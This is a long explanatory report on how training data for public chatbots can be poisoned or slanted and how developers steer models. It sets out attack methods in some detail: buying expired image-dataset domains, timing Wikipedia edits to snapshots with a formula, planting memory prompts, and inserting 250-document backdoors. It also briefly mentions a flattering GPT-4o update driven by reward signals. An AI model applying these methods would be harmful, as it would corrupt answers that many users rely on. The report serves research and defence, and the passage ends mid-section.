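# Data poisoning and steering in language models used by the public

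## What a public chatbot is made of and who can change its answers

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies have built chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok around these models, and people ask them about topics such as medicines, elections and shopping. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. Steering means changing a model's behaviour later, towards a chosen end, through further training, standing instructions, filters or the choice of sources. Mostly, outsiders do the poisoning and the company that runs the chatbot does the steering, but an employee can also poison data, and an outsider can steer a chatbot by planting instructions in a web page it reads.

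The word "steering" is neutral by itself. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses it to describe a plan to fix its own model by changing training and instructions to "explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy", meaning flattery of the user. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes is also steering it.

### One question on its way through

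When someone asks a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe to take with alcohol, much of what determines the answer happened months earlier.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the correct word a little more likely next time. A painkiller's name comes to predict words like "liver" or "avoid" because those words appeared near it on many pages, not because anyone entered facts about the drug.

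Almost anyone can write such a page. OpenAI lists text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and datasets third parties have put online among the training data for its GPT-6 Astra model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says pretraining text includes personal websites and blog posts, so a stranger's page may end up in a model's training data. Planted text might shift the answers everyone gets on a topic. It might also install a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, string or circumstance. Such a model could answer the alcohol question correctly in every test but wrongly only when the question contains one brand name. Anthropic and two British institutes needed just 250 documents to plant a crude backdoor in models of modest size.

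To the user, a false association from pretraining looks like any other sentence, and it can last as long as the model stays in service. Removing it is expensive. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, describes two ways to make a model "unlearn" data. Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch or from a saved earlier state. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights to cancel the influence of the unwanted records, which is cheaper but gives a weaker guarantee that the influence is gone. These methods are discussed for people who want their personal data removed from a model, but a poisoned page poses the same problem, and somebody has to find the page first.

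A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. It might well follow the question about alcohol with three more questions, as a page from a health forum would. Post-training teaches it to answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It first trains the model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. The model then produces its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training gives a chatbot its manner, including whether it opens with the warning about the liver or buries it, and how easily it gives in to a user who replies that two beers have never done him any harm.

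Post-training is the first part of the adjustable layer, which is everything about a model's behaviour that the developer can still change after pretraining. Changes made in post-training usually last until the next version, but the developer can restore an earlier version sooner. OpenAI finished releasing an overly flattering update of its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was quick because OpenAI had a good earlier version to return to.

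A habit learned in training can be much harder to remove. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a fondness for goblin metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which one reward signal happened to favour answers that mentioned creatures. "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training by then. For that model's use in Codex, its coding tool, the company added an instruction to suppress the goblins and published a command for users who wanted them back. The instruction hides the habit without changing the model's weights.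 Goblin metaphors are harmless, but a reward that happened to favour one brand of painkiller could presumably spread that preference in the same way, and far fewer people would notice.

When a user sends a question, the software puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a set of standing instructions from the developer or an operator (a company that builds its own product on the model), and the user usually can't see it. If a pharmacy chain runs the chatbot, it could add one line telling the model to refer all questions about alcohol to the shop's pharmacists, which would change the answer to such questions in every new conversation. Deleting the line would change it back, and either edit takes minutes. Developers routinely adjust their models this way. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a "Personality System Prompt Update" on 22 January 2026 that made one ChatGPT model more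 conversational. When xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up South African racial politics unasked in May 2025, xAI attributed the fault to the system prompt.

Many chatbots also keep a memory of the user, made up of notes from earlier conversations that the software adds to the input. A note that the user has liver disease should change the answer, but a note planted by someone else could change it too. According to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, Microsoft researchers reviewed links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that aimed to put promotional instructions into assistants' memories. Some firms hid these prompts behind "summarise with AI" buttons. A planted note affects only one account and lasts until someone deletes it, which the user is unlikely to do without knowing it exists.

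The chatbot may then search the web. In retrieval, the system fetches pages or documents while answering and adds their text to the model's input. A bad page about the painkiller affects only answers to questions that lead the search to it, and the user may see a link to the page. If the developer blocks the page, the next answer won't use it, unless a copy elsewhere takes its place. A page can also contain hidden commands to the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is meant to deal with this by ranking instructions: OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, then a set of defaults. Text from web pages has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it some. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking, but no separate mechanism guarantees that they will. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, instructions and data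 reach a language model through the same channel, and many attacks on finished chatbots depend on that.

A router and filters can also determine whether this model answers at all. The router may pass the question to a different model. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that moved sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, away from the model that would otherwise have handled them. Filters, often smaller models, check the question or the draft answer and can stop the exchange. Users usually see a change to a filter as a refusal or a missing answer, and the developer can reverse the change without altering the model's weights. Filters also make mistakes, sometimes on the same inputs that cause the model they check to fail.

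### Four histories of one wrong sentence

A chatbot might answer, "One or two drinks with this tablet are fine for most adults", when that is false for the drug in question. This could happen in at least four ways.

The answer could be a simple error, with the model confusing two drugs that have similar names. It could also reflect a slant in the training data. If most of the pages about the drug describe moderate drinking as harmless, a model trained to predict those pages will tend to do the same, although nobody intended it. The answer could also result from an attack, in which someone planted text in the training data or on a page that the chatbot retrieved. Or the developer could have adjusted the model on purpose, perhaps because users had complained about too many warnings or because a drug company was paying.

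The user sees the same sentence whether it results from an error, a slant in the data, an attack or a deliberate adjustment, but the remedies have little in common. Errors call for better training, slant for more balanced data, and attacks for security work. A deliberate adjustment may need no technical remedy, because the system is working as the developer intended.

Security research covers only some of the ways a chatbot can give bad answers. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their taxonomy because it needs no attacker. Their definition of an integrity violation is also narrow, since it requires someone to interfere with a system so that it performs badly against its *intended objectives*. A company that decides its chatbot should play down the risks of alcohol has changed the objectives, so by this definition the chatbot is working properly, though a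 user taking a painkiller might disagree.

Published rules make it somewhat easier to recognise when a chatbot's behaviour is unintended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public statement of intended behaviour lets people tell whether something is "a bug or a feature". If the rules call for objectivity and the chatbot favours a brand, something has gone wrong, but the cause is still hard to identify. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document, partly because it describes behaviour up to about three months ahead and partly because training sometimes teaches unintended behaviour. A departure from the rules might therefore result from a delay in updating the model, an accident in training, an attack, or the company breaking its promise to follow them.

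### Who can reach which part

The NIST taxonomy sorts attackers by what they control, which is more useful here than sorting them by motive. *Training data control* is the ability to insert or modify some of the training text. *Resource control* is the ability to change pages or documents that the model will take in while answering. *Query access* is the ability to send the model messages, which every user has. *Model control* is the ability to change the weights. The table applies these categories to five actors, but its entries for the developer and for governments go beyond the taxonomy.

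| Actor | What they can reach | NIST capability |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web author | Pages that may enter pretraining; pages that the chatbot may retrieve | Training data control, resource control |
| Data supplier or contractor | Datasets, example answers and ratings, before the developer uses them | Training data control |
| Employee | Whatever the job gives access to: data, reward signals, system prompt, filters, sometimes weights | Up to all four |
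| Developer or owner | Every stage, with the authority to change it | All four, but as the party that sets the objectives |
| Government | Its own web pages and datasets; the rest through the developer, by law, contract or pressure | The same as a web author, plus power over the developer |

Of the people who can change a chatbot's answers, web authors are the most numerous and have the least control. They can publish pages at almost no cost, but they cannot make a developer collect those pages or keep them. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need. A contractor who writes example answers is in a stronger position, because post-training uses far less text than pretraining and the developer picks it for quality, so each item probably counts for more. An employee whose job includes editing the system prompt may not need to alter training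 to change the answers.

Ordinary users have little influence on the answers other people get, because query access mostly lets them change their own conversations. The one exception is the flattering GPT-4o update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal, so this feedback affected the model's weights. Anyone can gain model control of an open-weight model by downloading and retraining it, but this changes only the downloaded copy. The danger is that someone will pass that copy on to others as if it were sound.

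Operators have less control than the owner. They can write a system prompt and choose the sources, within limits that the developer sets. Governments are harder to classify because a ministry can publish pages like anybody else but can also order a developer to change its chatbot's answers in one country. OpenAI commits to further transparency when it adapts ChatGPT in significant ways because of local laws, especially where human rights are at stake. However, OpenAI would be under government pressure in such cases, and it can keep this commitment only if it is free to disclose the changes.

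### What the user gets to see

The user in our painkiller example gets a fluent paragraph, perhaps with a link or two. The model's weights would be unreadable even if the user could see them. The system prompt, filters and reward signals are normally hidden, and OpenAI acknowledges that users "may not be aware of any developer or system messages". OpenAI may also insert system messages that operators who build on its models never see. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but OpenAI withholds that text, though it sometimes provides a summary.

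The basic trust problem is therefore that a fluent answer tells the user very little about how it was produced. A person can check the claim about alcohol against the leaflet in the box, but people tend to ask a chatbot to avoid looking for the leaflet, and for many questions no such source exists. Checking the process is harder still. OpenAI has made a clear and welcome pledge never to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose, but users cannot directly confirm that the company keeps it. Outsiders can sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its system prompt. In one set of tests that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a few stock requests recovered more than 60% of the prompts for certain models. A recovered prompt shows only one of several layers, as it stood on the day of the test.

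The system also keeps changing. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer ones. The company did not announce the flattering GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. On 10 January 2026 it reduced one model's reasoning time at two settings and accidentally did the same at a third, "Extended", which people choose when they want more careful answers. It restored that setting on 4 February and explained the mistake in a release note dated the same day.

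## How hostile and slanted text enters training data

A web page with false claims about a painkiller enters a model's training data only if the developer collects it, keeps it after removing duplicates and filtering for quality, and gives it some weight in the final mixture. These steps exclude most of the web, and the large AI companies disclose little about what remains.

### From a web page to a training set

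Collection starts with a crawler, a program that visits pages, saves them and follows their links to more pages. Many developers also use Common Crawl, which publishes a new batch of pages every month. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), puts each batch at roughly 2 billion items. The owner of a site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages, but crawlers can ignore it. The same file can point to a sitemap, a list of the site's pages, which makes the whole site much easier to copy.

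The developer then removes duplicates. Thousands of sites carry the same agency reports, recipes and legal notices, and a model trained on the same passage a thousand times tends to memorise it. An attacker who posts the same false page on a thousand sites may therefore end up with one copy in the training data. But a program that looks for copies of whole pages can miss a copied paragraph if the rest of each page is different.

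Quality filters discard much of what is left. Some are simple rules against pages with too few words, too many symbols or the same line over and over. Others are small models that score a page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, such as encyclopedia articles. These filters mostly measure how well a page is written and cannot check whether it is true. A well-written page with the false claim that the painkiller is safe with alcohol would probably pass more easily than a correct but garbled post on a health forum.

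Finally, the developer decides how much of each source to include in the training data, and the proportions vary widely. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, but 1.5% of the Pile, a later open collection. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), only some types of poison survive this rewriting.

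An attacker can get text into training data without owning a website by posting in the comment sections of other people's sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports detecting comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl. If that share holds for a whole release of 2 billion pages, nearly 70 million have comments, although moderators will have removed some of the worst ones. The paper also tested automated advertising as a way to insert text and concluded that it doesn't work.

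### Buying the addresses that a dataset points to

Researchers had known for years that a small amount of poisoned data could change a model, but they usually assumed that the attacker had already got it into the training data. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google, found two cheap ways for an attacker to do that without guessing which pages a developer would collect.

One poisoning attack exploits datasets that list the web addresses and captions of images instead of including the images themselves. Maintainers publish these lists because storing hundreds of terabytes of images is expensive and distributing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. To train on such a dataset, users run a program that downloads whatever is currently at each address, which may differ from what was there when the maintainer collected the list.

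When an image dataset is published as a list of web addresses and captions, the pictures at those addresses can later change because people only lease domain names. If a site's owner stops paying, anyone else can take over the name. An attacker downloads the list, looks up which domains no longer exist, and leases those with the lowest price per image. The attacker then puts new pictures at the old addresses, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives them with the old captions. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the list, but can choose addresses whose captions already contain a useful word.

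Carlini and colleagues calculated that buying $60 worth of expired domains would have given someone control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 images. Older lists contain more expired domains. Expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71% in LAION-400M, which came out in 2021. Even a new list can contain them. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released in August 2022, expired domains that cost under $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of its images.

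This matters mainly if people still download the old lists, so the researchers leased six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for that dataset, and if those images made up at least half of its requests to their domains. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only error messages.

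They also tested whether such a small share of bad pictures could do damage, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target images, they chose a label, took 1,000 pictures whose captions contained it (0.00025% of the dataset), and replaced them all with the target image. An image-recognition model trained on the result gave the wrong label to 60% of the targets. In a similar test on ten harmless images, a filter meant to catch pornography and similar material wrongly flagged about 90%.

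All of this concerns images, so it applies to chatbots mainly when they learn from images as well as text. Common Crawl distributes the saved pages themselves, so someone who buys a domain after a crawl can't change that release and could only hope to have their pages included in the next one.

The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used this attack and found none. In one dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and different images, but the owner was a speculator serving advertisements.

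After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. A downloading program can recompute the hash and discard images that don't match. The researchers added this check as an option to the most popular downloading program.

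Checking images against their original hashes is an effective defence, but it also rejects images that websites have changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A developer who insists on matches loses two thirds of the data. That probably explains why LAION-400M made the check optional, and why three more datasets came out without hashes after Carlini and colleagues first published their warning.

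### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

The other attack, which is more relevant to language models, targets the copies of Wikipedia that developers train on. Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site and instead offers a complete copy, or snapshot, which in 2022 it made on the 1st and 20th of each month. Anyone can add a false sentence to a page. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches the page before they do, the sentence stays in that snapshot permanently.

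The attacker therefore needs to know when the program will reach a particular article. It took nearly a day to get through English Wikipedia, but it worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers and at much the same speed each time. An attacker could work out the moment with a simple sum:

*time of the article in the new snapshot ≈ start of the new snapshot + (time of the article in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)*

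Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the start times of its snapshots but not the time when each article is copied. That time can be estimated from the public edit history, which records the time of every edit. The program must have copied an article between the last edit included in an old snapshot and the first edit left out, and the same comparison for neighbouring articles narrows the range. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the right moment on average. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

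A malicious edit misses the snapshot if it is made after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer removes it first. The researchers combined the chances of these two failures for each article and looked for the timing with the best average chance of success. They concluded that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would have entered the snapshot.

The researchers made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, so the figure is a calculation. It is best read as the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds. It doesn't mean that someone could have corrupted every fifteenth article, because Wikipedia blocks abusive users and limits how fast they can edit. The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could keep trying.

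Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. When the researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages, 22 were more vulnerable than English. Success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Snapshots of smaller Wikipedias take less time, so their timing is easier to predict. Developers also tend to rely more on Wikipedia in languages with less other text, so each false sentence has more influence.

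Carlini and colleagues suggested two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles into each snapshot in random order. Spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles from an attacker with bad timing or bad luck. Wikipedia could also delay each snapshot by a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, a day's wait would catch 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually revert, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the schedule.

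The paper's academic reviewers accepted it but complained that the attacks work only where standard protections are missing, and so reveal no new flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protections were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Both points are right, but the reply matters more to anyone who has to rely on the resulting models. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledged that neither remedy helps with Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no moderators to correct it.

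### Russian and Chinese propaganda in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls this "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with text for language models to pick up, either in training or while they search. Earlier investigations had found chatbots using Pravda pages from live searches. In April 2026, DFRLab published an audit of the Pravda pages that had reached Common Crawl.

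It found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site's robots.txt file helps crawlers find its articles by directing them to a sitemap. This is weak evidence of a plot against chatbots, because any publisher who wants readers from search engines does the same. The site was adding articles much faster than the archive was, so the crawler was still missing most of them.

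DFRLab's prediction that this material will "almost certainly skew" future models on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy goes further than its evidence. Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly release, they would make up 0.002% of it. A small share can still matter on a subject that few other pages cover, and some kinds of poisoning need only a few hundred documents. But whether these pages change a model's answers depends on which developers kept them, and DFRLab could not test for such changes. It needed a large, publicly available model that had only been pretrained, because post-training hides much of what a model has memorised. The best available was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, whose training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed.

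DFRLab tested Llama on older propaganda by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it continued with the original text. Llama continued a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article repeated the false story that the United States was running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times that year. This is good evidence that Llama's training data contained the text, though it may have come from another site that copied RT's article. The test doesn't show that Llama would repeat the claim if asked about laboratories in Ukraine, because continuing an article and answering a question are different tasks.

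DFRLab found no such trace of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from the operation's "Reliable Russian News" site by the end of 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, as it removes duplicates and scores pages for quality before training. But models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that recur often, so some of the pages may have been used in training without this method detecting them.

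Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media content under other guises. Many of their sites send an almost empty page and rely on JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, to fill in the article. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run that code, so it archived the pages without the articles. Press releases on the same sites didn't depend on JavaScript, and some seem to have entered training data. Llama reproduced, almost word for word, a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War. It also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge.

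The number of archived pages was evidently a poor guide to what the model had learned. RT's article, with 17 archived copies, left a clear trace, but DFRLab found no trace of thousands of pages from a covert operation. Being in Common Crawl only makes a page available to developers. DFRLab acknowledges this, so its claim that training data "has already been compromised" is weaker than it sounds. It still sensibly advises developers to search the archive for known propaganda sites before training on it. This matters most for smaller companies, which rely more on public data and tend to check it less.

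### Slant that needs no attacker

A government that controls its newspapers can influence chatbots without planning an attack on them. It fills the web with its own view for its own citizens and censors much of the rest, and AI companies collect what they find as training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in six studies, five of them about China, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They acknowledge that no single study settles the matter.

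The researchers first looked for state text in CulturaX, an open training dataset made by cleaning and deduplicating Common Crawl. They compared its Chinese-language documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles that human readers generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million of the 189 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword, while the share for documents about football or the weather was close to the average.

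This evidence goes further than DFRLab's evidence on Pravda because it shows that the text survived cleaning. The text would also be difficult to remove, since only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer who blocked every official domain would still collect most of them.

Waight and colleagues report that matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one. The comparison is a little unfair because it counts copied wording on any site but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they also searched for copies of Wikipedia's wording, the ratio fell to a still large 12 to one.

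CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested five of their models for memorised phrases. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted it as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the rest. Each model had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, at least as large a share as of the other phrases. The memorised phrases were very probably in the training data, although they didn't necessarily come from an official site.

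The researchers have since repeated the test on models from 2026 and report higher rates for newer and larger models in *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their companion website. They now look for the phrase anywhere in the answer instead of only at its start, and they instruct the new models to continue the text without comment. They rescored the old models' answers the same way but didn't give those models the new instruction, so the instruction may account for part of the increase.

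Only the third study directly measures how state text affects a model. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on news that the government had scripted, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary web pages from CulturaX. All three then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a baseline model and judged which were more favourable to China's government. The baseline was the original model with the same post-training but no extra Chinese text. If the extra training had no effect, the new version's answers would be judged more favourable about half the time.

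After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary web pages and unscripted news also moved the answers in the government's favour, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages said it was. The version trained on unscripted news denied it and called the political system a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news replied, "China is a democratic country." The effect also spread to questions in other languages, particularly those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

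This result is causal because the versions differed only in their training text. But the model was small, and the experiment favoured a large effect. The scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to affect a model more than earlier text does, and the training data contained almost no other Chinese text to offset them. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 addresses only some of these doubts. The researchers ask for caution on this point in an article for a general audience, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

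If commercial models were trained on the same material, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from the Chinese-language question. The assistants judged that answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China. For questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is about what guessing would give.

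When a language model was the judge, the figures for questions about China were 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the larger model from each company showed the bigger gap. For several models, the preference extended to Russia and North Korea, but it did not appear for Britain or the United States.

The fifth study used real questions about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers leaned the same way. Only 30% of the political requests in Chinese in the ChatGPT collection sought information or an opinion. Half asked for text such as a school essay or something for work, and a slant in that text could reach people who never used the chatbot.

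These two studies show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they can't show that state media are the reason. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China on average, even without a government script, and a model that learns from them would show the same gap. The pretraining experiment makes state media a plausible cause, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can retrain their models without the state text to see how much of the gap would go away.

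The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, including Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Iceland. A government's control of its own media in these countries affects most of what people write in the language, which wouldn't be true of Spanish or Arabic. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in the local language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its leaders and institutions compared with the English ones. In the freest countries, there was little difference between the two, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

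This is a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from Iceland in many other ways. They may have less text online or more citizens who are afraid to criticise their government, which would also slant the text but isn't the same as state media. The researchers did rule out a few simpler explanations. The pattern remained when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and it appeared only in questions about the country itself, so it wasn't caused by some languages producing warmer answers about everybody.

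The models in the original paper are now old, but *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the companion website, repeats the last study with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and finds the same relationship. Some of the comparisons are incomplete because the researchers now leave out questions that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5.

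The evidence that state media have already influenced American chatbots is strong, though the size of the influence is unknown. It isn't data poisoning in the sense used here, because nobody has shown that governments meant to influence the models. The researchers have no evidence that they did, but expect governments to try now that the effect is public. A government that tried would start with some advantages. State outlets tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access, and some, like the *New York Times*, are suing to keep AI companies from using their work without payment. As a result, crawlers collect more state media and less independent reporting than they would if both were equally available.

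Publishing text on the web also gives a government less influence over a model than controlling its developer does. When the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 gave the answer more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese regulation, so the Chinese government has more direct ways to shape its answers than publishing newspapers that end up in training data.

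### Protest poisoning and the filters

Some people now poison training data openly, as a protest against AI. Artists started earlier with tools such as Nightshade, which changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that make it harder for a model to learn from. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain asked website owners to help damage language models. Owners can do this by adding links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism, citing *The Register*, adds that the project's members work for major American AI companies, but this claim comes from a single source close to the project and deserves some doubt.

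How much of this material gets through filtering depends on how low-quality it looks. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines it first in Common Crawl and then in FineWeb, an open pretraining dataset filtered from Common Crawl. One tool it covers, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of automatically generated pages. Common Crawl saved 53 of these pages in 2025, 36 of them in two crawls. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from those two crawls and found one page from the maze. They expected about one, because in their reconstruction FineWeb's filters keep 3.0% of such pages.

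Poison Fountain's corrupted code was much better at getting past filters. When the researchers ran it through the filters for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, 93.6% passed, even though an audit found defects in 66.5% of the code it checked. The filters examine whether a file looks like normal code, and this code does. State-scripted news has the same advantage because it is grammatical, well edited and written in complete sentences. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends that developers check whether content is correct or where it came from. Both take much more work than counting symbols, and the 12% figure for Chinese state text suggests that checking the source often won't be enough.

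Protesters who publish broken code can't control who trains on it, so they may harm models they didn't mean to target. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large companies are hard to poison because they filter and review their data heavily. Hospitals, banks and public agencies often use specialised models with narrower training data and fewer checks, and a bad document could do more harm there.

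## How poisoned documents change a trained model

A planted page that gets through collection and filtering becomes one of billions of pages in the training data. Its effect depends more on how many of the other pages contradict it than on how many there are in total.

### Why a made-up word is easier to poison than a familiar fact

In pretraining, the training program splits passages into tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts the weights one batch of passages at a time. The passages' effects on the weights add up when the passages agree and partly cancel out when they disagree.

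Suppose 250 planted pages claim that a painkiller is safe with alcohol and 10,000 honest pages warn against it. A model that reproduced the proportions in its training data would make the false claim about 2.4% of the time. If the developer collected twenty times as much text and the attacker added no more pages, the data would contain about 200,000 honest pages and the same 250 planted ones, and that rate would fall to about 0.12%.

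A backdoor avoids this competition. If the 250 pages contain a made-up word followed by nonsense, no honest page shows anything else following that word. Nonsense follows it 100% of the time, whether the training set is small or large:

*planted share = planted pages ÷ (planted pages + pages that contradict them)*

Real models do more than count. They also generalise from similar passages, and they learn a pattern only after it has appeared a number of times, neither of which the formula includes. Clean text can also weaken a backdoor without containing the trigger, because training on it changes weights that the backdoor depends on. Still, the formula suggests that a backdoor should need about the same number of poisoned pages however large the training set is, while a false claim about a well-covered subject should need more as the training set grows. Researchers have tested the prediction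 about backdoors fairly thoroughly, but mostly with very simple backdoors.

### The same 250 documents in small and large models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share of training data that is poisoned matters at all. Researchers used to measure poison by this share. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning the same share requires more planted pages, and a large enough model would seem safe from anyone who couldn't publish a huge number of them.

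The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text, and ran each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times. Each poisoned document began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

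To measure the attack's success, the researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A perplexity of 200 means that each token is as hard to guess, on average, as a random pick from 200 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100, the attack failed.

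A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the total amount of poison was small:

*250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens*

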